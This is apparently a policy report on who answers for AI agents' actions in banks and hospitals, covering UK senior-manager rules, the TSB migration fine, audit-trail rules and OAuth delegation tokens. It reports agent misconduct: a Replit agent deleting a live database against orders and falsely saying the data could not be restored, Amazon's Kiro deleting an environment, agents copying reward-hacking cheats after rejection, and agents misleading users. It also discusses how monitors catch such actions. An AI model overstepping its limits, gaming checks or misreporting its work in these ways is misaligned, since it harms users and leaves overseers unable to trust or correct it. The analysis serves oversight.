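Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Psychologists call the human version diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander leaves the problem to someone else. Once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap between single agents and teams fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation was weaker in their other programming task, a news recommender that was supposed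 to avoid misinformation, where the gaps were also smaller.

On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap. Neither did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety, or making them report concerns to the project manager. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and the power to change any part of it, worked better on most models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification.

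This result is limited evidence because all the models came from Anthropic and human managers may behave differently. The safety lead was also an agent, so appointing one like it doesn't give the FCA a person to question. Still, the result suggests that a bank shouldn't expect one agent's review of another to make up for hiring fewer clerks. It also fits the idea that responsibility does the most good when it comes with the power to change things.

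Catching one bad action may not prevent the next, either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Most agents copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the bank's agents learn from a shared log of past refunds, a manager who rejects a bad refund should also remove it from the log. She can do this only if she knows the log exists and has permission to edit it.

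### Two incidents and who answered for them

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then generated a message saying that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and recovered it.

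Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered for the deletion by publicly calling it unacceptable, offering a refund and announcing that Replit would separate customers' test databases from their live ones. No regulator made him do this. Lemkin had been in charge of the agent, watching it closely and giving it clear orders, but his orders could not block it from deleting the data. Separating the databases would have stopped the deletion, and Replit could do that much more easily than Lemkin could.

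The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let the company's own agent, Kiro, change a live system two months earlier. The agent deleted and rebuilt a computing environment. For 13 hours, customers in part of China could not use a tool for tracking their cloud spending, though they did not lose business records. Amazon attributed the incident to user error rather than AI, because the engineer involved had wider permissions than expected.

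Amazon blamed the person nearest the machine, which is the pattern Elish describes. Its account has some merit, because people decide what permissions to grant and narrower ones would have prevented the outage. But "user error" refers to the engineer who used the permissions, and it would be at least as useful to know who was responsible for granting them. Amazon later required a second person to review changes to live systems, which suggests that it saw a weakness in its process as well as in one employee's conduct.

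Users have also reported many smaller cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and a language model classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions. The model rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, so they can't show how common such events are.

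### The case for naming someone further up

Some financial officials share the critics' doubts about reviewers but draw a different conclusion. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board said in May that having people oversee individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. The officials think institutions should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before they used the technology.

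A clerk with 43 seconds is therefore not a safeguard for the refund agent. The executive is accountable for whether the agent had sensible limits, whether anyone tested it and whether someone could stop it. She had a choice about all three, so the charge that she is a scapegoat is much weaker.

Many firms take a similar view. The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its summary records that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record that members from finance and technology companies also said human review may not be practical everywhere. They suggested war games, in which staff simulate failures to see how a system responds. They also discussed "execution boundaries",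 which are ordinary software controls between a model's reasoning and the actions it can take. These are the views of firms and individual members, not Bank policy, and firms have a financial interest in safeguards that need fewer staff.

Officials still want human approval for some individual actions. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report from October, describes a call for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. This is compatible with the May comments if approval is one of the controls the executive answers for and doesn't replace the others. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for an AI "kill switch" ahead of regulation.

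### Where that answer works

The officials' approach works well when failures show up in the totals and the bank can reverse them. Suppose a model update raises false records from 20 a day to 200. An automatic alert on how many complaints the agent decides in the customer's favour would probably catch this within a day, without anyone reading the files. If the refunds manager then took two hours to stop the agent, it would make about 170 more refunds, worth at most £83,000. The executive could have arranged the alert in advance, so it is fair to ask her why she didn't.

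Some evidence suggests that monitoring can catch what a user would miss. In five incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn partly from tests of AI companies' models, agents took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in any of the incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all "if applied". An executive can't inspect every action, but she can make sure someone applies the monitoring.

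### Where it fails

The approach fails when a single mistake is enough to harm someone. If a health insurer's agent wrongly deletes an allergy from a patient's file, the power to stop the agent is useless once the patient has received a drug they're allergic to. Either someone with enough time to check such deletions must approve them, or the agent shouldn't be able to make them. If the insurer does neither, the executive is still accountable for that choice, but that doesn't protect the patient.

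It also fails when the important controls belong to a supplier. The retail executive can set the £500 limit herself, but she can't retest the agent after a change that nobody told her about. Reasonable steps might include a contract that requires the supplier to notify her of changes. If every supplier refused, she could only choose whether to use the agent at all, and she should answer for that decision rather than for the details of the model.

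A less obvious weakness is that the bank checks its own agent's work. Chipo P, an individual who responded to an FSB consultation on AI, objects that all 12 practices the FSB proposed rely on the institution to verify its own AI's output. Making the executive accountable instead of the clerk doesn't solve this. The executive who must show that the agent passed its tests may also have promised the board £2 million a year in savings, and she can often influence how hard the tests are.

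Finally, the named person may have no real power over the agent. The operations manager listed as owner of 300 agents can't know what most of them do, and a refunds manager who needs a committee's permission to stop one is in much the same position as the clerk with 43 seconds. The officials' argument justifies naming the person who can change the limits, order the tests and stop the agent, but not naming someone more junior just to fill in the owner field in the register.

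## Whether personal accountability changes how firms behave

The retail executive can lower the refund agent's limit or have the agent tested or stopped. Naming her is only worthwhile if having to answer for the results makes her use those powers better. If she could lose her bonus or her career over a failure, she has a reason to spend her own time and the bank's money on preventing it. And since everyone knows the job is hers, she can't assume that a colleague is doing it.

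But she can also protect herself in ways that don't help customers. She might commission a 90-page risk assessment that nobody reads, so that she has something to show an investigator. She might refuse to use the agent at all, even if it would be useful. Or she might ask the refunds manager to sign a monthly statement that the agent is working properly, which would shift blame for any failure towards the manager. Fear of a sanction could lead to any of these as easily as to better testing, and the bank would look more careful to an outsider in every case.

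### When having to explain yourself makes you more careful

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological experiments and concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how the decision was made than about how it turned out. It also helps if people don't know the audience's views, because those who do tend to say what the audience wants to hear.

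The Senior Managers Regime meets several of these conditions. The executive knows in advance what she answers for, and the reasonable steps test is about what she did. But an investigator reviewing her decision already knows that it ended badly and will find that hard to ignore. Detailed guidance would make the last condition harder to meet, since an executive who knows exactly which documents the FCA likes will probably produce them.

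Two experiments are closer to the refund agent's case. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people work with an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss or repeat the aid's errors. But in an earlier study of professional pilots, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but perhaps conscientious pilots simply do both. Even if feeling accountable does help, it is much harder for a bank to create that feeling than to put someone's name in a register.

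### What bankers told their regulator

The UK regime followed a parliamentary commission's report in 2013. The commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Its report also called for a change in bank culture, and every witness agreed that one was needed, according to Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*

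The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) is the fullest official attempt to find out whether the regime worked. The PRA interviewed practitioners, advisers and supervisors, reviewed its own regulatory data, and surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms along with individual senior managers. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour, as did 96% of firms.

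Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions concerned. I don't think the size matters much, because 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 quite accurately. There are two bigger problems. The PRA was asking people whose jobs depend on its approval whether its own policy had worked. It also asked about behaviour "among regulated financial institutions" in general, so a manager could say yes without having changed her own behaviour. The PRA acknowledged the first problem and advised some caution in reading the results.

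It also cited the Banking Standards Board's annual survey of employees at its member firms. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. I would give these answers more weight than the 94%, because employees were describing their own bosses and were not speaking to a regulator. But the group of employees surveyed changed over that period, and banks had also faced years of new pay rules and large fines, so the regime may explain only part of the increase.

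UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported that banks had become more cautious about taking risks, according to Mondaq. This fits two of the predictions equally well, that firms become more careful and that they become timid, because a bank would report more caution whether it was rejecting dangerous agents or useful ones.

Oxford Law Blogs (2023) found that the regime did not seem to have put off good candidates. Bankers had warned that it would mean "heads on sticks" and make senior staff harder to recruit, as Jones reported for Reuters. The PRA heard a milder concern, that firms might choose new managers who resembled the old ones because they expected the regulator to approve such candidates more readily.

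### Where there is something to measure

All of this is opinion about behaviour. The PRA also had a few harder numbers, which offer less support for the regime. Firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut the bonus of someone responsible. But firms were already making such cuts under older pay rules, and the data did not confirm that the regime had any additional effect.

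Firms must also tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, who between them held roughly 7,850 posts. It received another 104 about certified staff, people below that level whose firms must check every year that they are fit for their jobs. The PRA called the total modest and said it didn't know what the right number would be. Senior managers may have been behaving very well, or firms may have preferred to let people leave quietly.

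These figures don't show whether the regime reduced misconduct or risk, because none compares firms that had joined it with similar firms that hadn't yet. The academic article *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* draws on research on organisational culture to argue that the regime can help supervisors improve a firm's culture, but that a counterproductive culture may develop instead if managers see enforcement as rigid.

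Nineteenth-century New England banks provide better evidence that personal exposure changes how bankers behave. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied these banks after states began to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors. A banker who married after the change had less to lose if his bank failed than one who married before it. Banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s.

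That evidence includes a measured outcome and a comparison group, and it supports the basic claim. But those bankers stood to lose family wealth if the bank failed, even if they had been careful, whereas a British executive who took reasonable steps loses nothing under the duty of responsibility.

### One fine in four and a half years

The threat of enforcement also has to be believable. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years of SMCR* (2020) reports figures that the consultancy Bovill obtained under freedom of information law. Between March 2016 and September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, some of them for breaches of older standards. The two counts may overlap, and both stop in 2020, so adding them would not give a current total.

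In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, over his attempt to identify a whistleblower. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* describes a 2023 fine, on Carlos Abarca of TSB, as the first under the regime that the law firm knew of. That description omits Staley's earlier fine. Staley was fined for something he did himself, whereas Abarca was fined for how he oversaw other people's work, a difference that matters for agents.

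One fine among 7,850 posts over four and a half years is about one a year for every 35,000 posts. Even if a fine always ended a career worth £3 million in future earnings, the expected cost to an executive would be about £85 a year, far less than the £20,000 that the refund agent might add to her bonus. That average understates the threat to an executive whose department has already failed, since most executives never preside over a serious breach. Investigations are also unpleasant and much more common than fines. And the low count can't prove that the regime failed, because a regime that deterred everybody would produce no fines. Still, fear of a formal penalty seems unlikely to explain most of the change that bankers described.

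The PRA's more plausible explanation is that it uses the regime mainly for supervision. In its letters after important meetings, it increasingly asks firms to name the senior manager responsible for fixing each major risk. Around 70% of its supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Some firms also reported practical improvements, including better handovers between senior staff.

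Personal accountability could change how firms manage agents even if nobody is fined. Suppose a supervisor asks the accountable executive who can stop the refund agent at six on a Friday evening. The executive finds that only a committee can, and it next meets on Tuesday. She would probably fix this before replying. But the supervisor has to know enough about agents to ask, and has to notice if the reply is evasive.

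### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its IT from Lloyds' systems to a new platform. SABIS, a technology company in the same group as TSB, was responsible for building and running the platform with help from its own suppliers. The data transferred safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Some of the disruption lasted for months.

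Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. His Statement of Responsibilities covered the bank's IT and the migration programme, and the bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services. He had been a senior manager under the regime since it began, more than two years before the migration. He was named about as clearly as anyone could be, but the migration still went wrong. Nobody can say how it would have gone if his responsibilities had been vaguer. Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the original date, and the PRA accepted that he never meant to migrate before the bank was ready.

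Much of the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) is about a letter SABIS wrote on 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move, saying it was confident the platform was ready. The letter gave early results from tests, some of them unfinished, and referred to confirmations SABIS had received or expected from its own critical suppliers. Those confirmations had caveats, and parts of the letter described what SABIS expected to happen instead of work it had completed. In a memo recommending that the bank go ahead, Abarca wrote a single paragraph saying that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied TSB could rely on its letter. He didn't attach the letter, and the board's papers didn't include it.

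The PRA found that he had failed to get enough assurance that SABIS was ready to operate the platform. He knew that SABIS's suppliers had given it confirmations, but he had not checked whether SABIS had assessed those confirmations critically. He also had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with the first services to be moved. The Stack quotes a further finding that, eight weeks before the migration, SABIS's arrangements for managing its suppliers still didn't fully comply with TSB's outsourcing policy.

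In April 2023, five years after the failure, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. TSB had already paid the PRA and the FCA a combined £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

### If the supplier's letter is about an agent

Suppose the refund agent's vendor writes to the retail executive in March to say that the new model has passed its tests and is ready to use. On the PRA's reasoning, she can't just take the vendor's word for it. Her team should find out which tests the vendor has finished and whether any involved disputed charges or changes to customers' records. The vendor relies on a model developer, much as SABIS relied on its suppliers, so her team should also ask whether the vendor did its own testing or only repeated the developer's results. If the last update caused odd refunds, she should reassess the vendor before she accepts another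 update. If she recommends the update to the board, she should include the caveats.

She could do all of this without knowing how a language model works. The immediate causes at TSB were largely faults in configuration, capacity and coding, but the PRA fined Abarca for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurance, not for failing to spot those faults. An executive can avoid that mistake without being a programmer, so the case is fairly encouraging for people who want to make named executives accountable for agents.

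The comparison is weaker in other respects. TSB's migration had a date, a board decision and a long period of preparation, whereas a vendor may change an agent's instructions at any time without announcing it. The PRA also said that the care it required was proportionate to the risk of a complex, large-scale programme, so it would presumably require less for £500 refunds. Abarca's breach concerned the PRA's rules on outsourcing, and a bank that bought its agent as ordinary software might argue that those rules don't apply. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

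### Whether executives stop firms treating fines as a price

Mills thinks personal accountability could stop firms in an AI arms race from treating fines as a cost of business. He gives no example of an executive who held back a system for this reason, so his argument depends on the incentive being strong enough.

UK rules do make it harder for firms to remove the incentive, because a firm may not pay a regulator's fine for one of its managers or insure them against it. Abarca therefore had to pay his own fine, whereas TSB's shareholders bore the bank's penalty, which was almost 600 times the size of his.

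However, a firm can still pay its executives more for taking risky jobs. If the expected cost of a sanction is about £85 a year, the extra salary would be trivial, and even at a hundred times that figure, £8,500, the firm could afford it. Mills's argument therefore depends on regulators pursuing enough cases, or on executives fearing something that salary doesn't easily replace, such as a ban or public disgrace. In an arms race, that fear would have to be strong, because an executive who hesitates may lose her job to someone more willing to take the risk.

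### Cases about automated systems

Abarca's case is about conventional IT. Some regulators have pursued individuals in cases involving AI, but over what they said about it. In 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, alleging that he told investors the app used AI to complete purchases when contractors were doing the work by hand. Such a case is about honesty towards investors, so the retail executive couldn't learn from it how closely to watch a real agent.

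An older failure in automated trading, at the US broker Knight Capital, is more relevant. In August 2012 a faulty program sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. An SEC rule already required the chief executive of such a firm to certify its trading controls every year. The SEC fined the firm $12 million and brought no case against an individual in that settlement. Knight had a named executive and a ruinous amount of money at stake, but still lacked adequate controls. The threat of consequences does little to improve a firm's controls if nobody there recognises the risk.

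The hardest problem in applying the bankers' evidence to agents may be that executives don't know which mistakes to look for. The PRA finished its evaluation in 2020, when the managers it surveyed were mostly responsible for people and for software that followed fixed rules. An executive supervising clerks knows roughly what to check because she has seen clerks make mistakes. With an agent, she may put the same effort into checking the wrong things, perhaps refund amounts, and miss false records. The surveys give some reason to expect that accountability would make her try harder, but they don't show that her bank would have fewer false records.

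### The UK is making the regime lighter

Mills relies on the regime to restrain firms, but the government and both regulators are trying to halve its burden. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) says they want to keep individual accountability robust as they do so. The first set of changes, to areas such as temporary cover, references and updating responsibility documents, mostly took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

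The second set is much bigger. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* commits the government to removing the certification rules, including the yearly checks, from primary legislation. On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the PRA opened consultations on what would follow. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the proposals as a way to support growth.

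EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects the changes to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they spend complying with the regime. This implies that they now spend roughly £434 million a year. Some of that presumably pays for real checks, but the regulators evidently think much of it pays for paperwork, as one of the rival predictions would suggest.

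For some senior posts, firms would notify the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings about this change. The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. As a safeguard, it is relying on the duty of responsibility and the senior managers' conduct rules, which would still apply to people in those posts.

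None of this is law yet. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA expects to publish final requirements in the first half of that year and bring them in during the second. That depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which had not become law when *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) discussed it on 4 November.

The retail executive would still answer for the refund agent after these reforms. If the refunds manager, who works below her, is one of the 139,000, the bank would still have to make sure that the manager is competent but would no longer have to certify her every year. The UK is therefore keeping personal accountability for executives while easing the formal requirements on the people most likely to own an agent. A regulator that wanted a named owner for every agent would be moving in the opposite direction.

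The reform could also provide some of the missing evidence, because researchers could compare the conduct of these staff before and after they leave the certification regime. But under the same proposals, firms would report most disciplinary cases below senior manager level only if they ended in a final written warning or dismissal. The number of reported cases would then fall even if conduct stayed the same.

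## Whether each agent action can be traced to a person

If the FCA asks about a false entry in a customer's file, the retail executive first has to find out whether a clerk, the refund agent, or the agent using a clerk's login wrote it. If she can't tell, she will struggle to show that she had any control over the agent, and the bank won't know which other files to check.

Health care and medicines manufacturing have had rules for decades that link changes in records to people, because a wrong entry can injure a patient. But these rules were written mostly with human users in mind.

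### A hospital can log the agent without naming anyone

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers electronic health information kept by hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2003) requires each organisation to identify an official responsible for its security policies and procedures. That official is not responsible for each change to a patient's chart.

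Two other requirements relate more closely to individual changes. The organisation must give every user a unique name or number, and it must have a way to record and examine activity in its systems. It must also review those records regularly.

Suppose a hospital's agent deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's chart. The HIPAA Security Rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access" and lets hospitals grant access rights to software programs as well as to people. The hospital can therefore give the agent its own number, and the log will show that agent 14 made the deletion. But the rule doesn't require the hospital to connect agent 14 to a person. The rule is stricter about hardware. When someone moves a computer or a disk, the hospital must record any person responsible or document why that would be unreasonable.

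If the agent logs in as a nurse, the log wrongly names her as the person who acted. The hospital could discipline her for sharing her password, because the rule requires it to sanction staff who break its security policies. Disciplining her wouldn't explain why the allergy entry disappeared.

The Department of Health and Human Services has proposed amendments to the HIPAA Security Rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action. The law firm suspects that only the less controversial proposals will make it into the final rule.

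### Signatures that belong to one person

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much stricter rule for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11. It applies to records that other FDA rules require, such as the batch record that shows how a factory made a particular batch of tablets. Lab Manager's *What Is 21 CFR Part 11 and How Does It Apply* explains that Part 11 also covers an AI system that creates or modifies such a record.

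The rule *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997) requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual and bars anyone else from reusing it. The company must verify that individual's identity before issuing the signature. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Companies must also have written policies that hold people accountable for actions "initiated under their electronic signatures".

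Under Part 11, an agent can't sign a record because it isn't an individual. If an agent uses a technician's ID and password to approve a batch record, the company has broken the rule that only a signature's genuine owner may use it. Part 11 therefore already requires a named human for every step that needs a signature, whatever software did the work beforehand.

Many changes to a record don't need a signature, though. For these, Part 11 relies on a computer-generated audit trail that records the time of every entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not hide earlier information, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The rule refers to "operator entries and actions" without defining an operator. A factory could argue that its agent isn't one, but an inspector is unlikely to accept that as a reason for a gap in the trail.

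Companies must also run "authority checks" so that only authorised individuals can alter a record, a requirement that is harder to reconcile with agents. Read literally, it would prevent an agent from altering any record. It is more plausible to treat the agent as a tool that an authorised individual uses, but then the company must be able to identify that individual.

An existing FDA rule, 21 CFR 211.188, requires batch records to identify the people who perform and check each significant step in production. If automated equipment performs the step, the record must identify the person who checks the equipment's work. This links the machine's action to a named person, though that person isn't quite an action approver because the check may come after the step. Computers can count as automated equipment under the FDA's rules, so the same requirement could plausibly cover an agent that carries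 out a production step.

The FDA has said little about agents specifically. DnXT, which sells software to drug companies, claims in *The Problem Nobody Has Solved Yet* (2026) that neither the FDA nor its European and Japanese counterparts had published specific guidance on changes that AI initiates in these systems. It describes its own design for recording such changes as an interpretation. Eglovitch's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (2025) reports that experts at a December 2025 conference asked the FDA to be clearer about AI that companies use to develop or make a product but that isn't part of the product.

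According to the Digital Medicine Society's summary of the FDA's expectations for data from digital devices, the audit trail must link each piece of data to its originator, which may be a person, a system or a device. The FDA seems willing to accept a machine as the source of an entry, as long as the trail makes that clear.

### Europe's draft annexes

European medicines factories follow the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. Annex 11 of those guidelines covers computerised systems and dates from 2011. In 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international scheme through which medicines inspectorates cooperate, jointly consulted on a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI.

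The 2011 annex doesn't mention shared accounts, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*. Under the 2025 draft, every user should have a personal account, and any shared account that can change data is a violation of data integrity. The audit trail should record who made a change, what they changed, when and why, including the old and new values. No user should be able to edit the trail, and if somebody can switch it off, doing so should create an entry.

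The draft is thorough about people, but its wording fits agents badly. It calls for an audit trail that logs "all manual user interactions", and a change that an agent makes through a software connection isn't obviously manual. The drafters surely meant to include such changes, since the next clause requires the trail to identify unambiguously the user who made a change. Deleting "manual" would remove the doubt. The requirement to record a reason is also weaker for an agent, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for any edit, and nobody can interview it afterwards, as they could an employee, to find out whether the reason was true.

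PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* largely avoids the problem of tracing an agent's actions to a person, because it covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It advises against using generative AI and large language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under this draft, a factory shouldn't use a language-model agent to edit batch records, since the edits would directly affect data integrity. In less critical work, qualified staff should be responsible for checking that the model's output is suitable.

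Annex 22, including its exclusion of language models, is not settled. The draft drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had expected a final text by the end of the year. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing the exclusion because some respondents supported allowing language models. The agency planned a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consult experts on guardrails, accountability and human oversight. If the final annex allows language models in critical work, the word "manual" in the other annex will matter much more.

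### Rules that give the agent an identity of its own

Under newer rules, software can count as a user. EU Regulation 2024/1774 covers information security at financial firms. Under one of its recitals, in the copy published by Springlex (2024), firms should uniquely identify the "individuals and systems" that access their information and allow shared accounts only in exceptional cases. A recital explains a rule and isn't binding by itself. Still, a bank in Dublin whose refund agent falls outside the AI Act's logging duty would be unwise to let that agent share an account with its clerks.

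The most explicit official text on agents is *Identity and access management* (2026), a chapter of the Australian Signals Directorate's Information Security Manual. The directorate, the country's cyber security agency, added controls for agents to the chapter in September 2026. Under these controls, each agent should have a unique identity, separate from staff accounts and other agents. The organisation should keep a register that lists each agent's owner, its business purpose, the accounts and credentials it uses, and the tools and data it can reach. The manual is written for government bodies and large organisations, and private companies generally don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

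This is close to a published expectation that every agent have an agent owner, though the control doesn't require the owner to be a person. Under the same chapter, the organisation should record who authorised each human user's access, when they did so, and when someone last reviewed it. The list for agents includes none of these, so a bank that kept both records exactly as described would know who authorised a new clerk's access to the payment system, but perhaps not who authorised an agent's.

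### Following one £120 refund

A register identifies the agent's owner, but not whose authority the agent used to make a particular payment. That information has to be sent with the request.

Engineers already have a standard way to trace an agent's action to a person. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a technical standard from 2020, extends a system that many websites use to let one program act on a person's behalf without learning her password. The program carries a token, a small signed file that other systems can check. Under RFC 8693, the token's "sub" (subject) field can identify the person whose authority the agent is using, and its "act" (actor) field can identify the agent.

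Suppose a customer complains that the bank wrongly charged him £120 in overdraft fees. The bank has already registered its refund agent and given it a cryptographic key to prove its identity. That morning, the refunds manager logged in with her own credentials and authorised the agent to issue refunds of up to £500, her own limit.

The agent decides to refund the £120. It requests permission from the bank's authorisation server to make the payment, sending one token that represents the manager and another that proves the agent's identity. The server checks that this agent may act for this manager. It then issues a new token that works only with the payment system and expires after five minutes. The payment system checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the amount before it pays.

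The refund agent delegates correcting the customer's file to a records agent, which needs its own token. The server issues one that still lists the manager as the subject, but lists the records agent as the current actor and the refund agent as the previous actor.

| Time | Event | Authority of ("sub") | Acting ("act") | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Server issues a token | Refunds manager | Refund agent | One refund on this account, up to £500, within five minutes |
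| 10:14:05 | Payment system pays £120 | Refunds manager | Refund agent | |
| 10:14:06 | Server issues a token | Refunds manager | Records agent, called by refund agent | One correction to this account's fee history, within two minutes |
| 10:14:09 | Records agent corrects the file | Refunds manager | Records agent, called by refund agent | |

If the correction is wrong, an investigator can work back from the last line through the records agent and the refund agent to the manager. The bank's delegation of authority should show who gave the manager her £500 limit, and its Statements of Responsibilities show which executive answers for refunds.

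The token names both the manager and the agent so that the log can distinguish their actions. In the easier design, the token would name only the manager. Every system would then treat the agent as her, and the log would show that she personally corrected the file at 10:14:09. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation and permits it. A bank that wants a useful audit trail has to choose delegation, in which both identities stay visible.

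The bank has to set up some of the protection itself. In ordinary OAuth, a permission is a short label such as "issue refunds", so the £500 limit needs either a more detailed permission format or a check inside the payment system. RFC 8693 also doesn't guarantee that the sub-agent gets narrower powers than the agent that called it, so the bank must configure its server to enforce this.

The manager goes home at six, but the agent works day and night. If the bank let her morning authorisation run for months, her name would appear on thousands of refunds she has had no recent reason to think about. If it let the agent act on its own authority overnight, the token would not include any person's name. It would probably be better for a manager on duty to renew the authorisation at each shift, and for the agent to stop if nobody does.

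### A log that shows when someone has altered it

The table is only useful as evidence if nobody can quietly change it later. Engineers make a log tamper-evident with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Each new entry *e*ₙ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

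If someone changes the £120 in the second entry to £20, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it.

An administrator who controls the whole log could change the entry and then recalculate every later fingerprint. To prevent this, the bank can send the latest fingerprint every hour to an outside service that the administrator can't alter. The administrator could then rewrite only entries made since the last fingerprint was sent, which at 2,000 refunds a day is about 83 refunds.

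The log would cost little to store. With 2,000 refunds and 200 record changes a day, and two log entries for each, the bank would write about 1.6 million entries a year. At a kilobyte each, these would fit on a cheap memory stick. Keeping everything the agent read before each decision would take much more space and create another store of customers' personal data to protect.

### What the standards bodies are working on

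Token exchange works well inside one bank because the bank controls its own server and can decide what every name means. Agreement between organisations is less advanced.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April on how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents. It also asked about non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme note for a talk on 10 November. The project to demonstrate the technology was still only planned at that point.

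The paper is part of a wider NIST initiative on agent standards. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* describes the initiative as combining industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. NIST is also holding listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption in finance, health care and education. None of this binds a bank or a hospital, and a vendor could not yet accurately advertise a product as meeting a NIST standard for agent identity.

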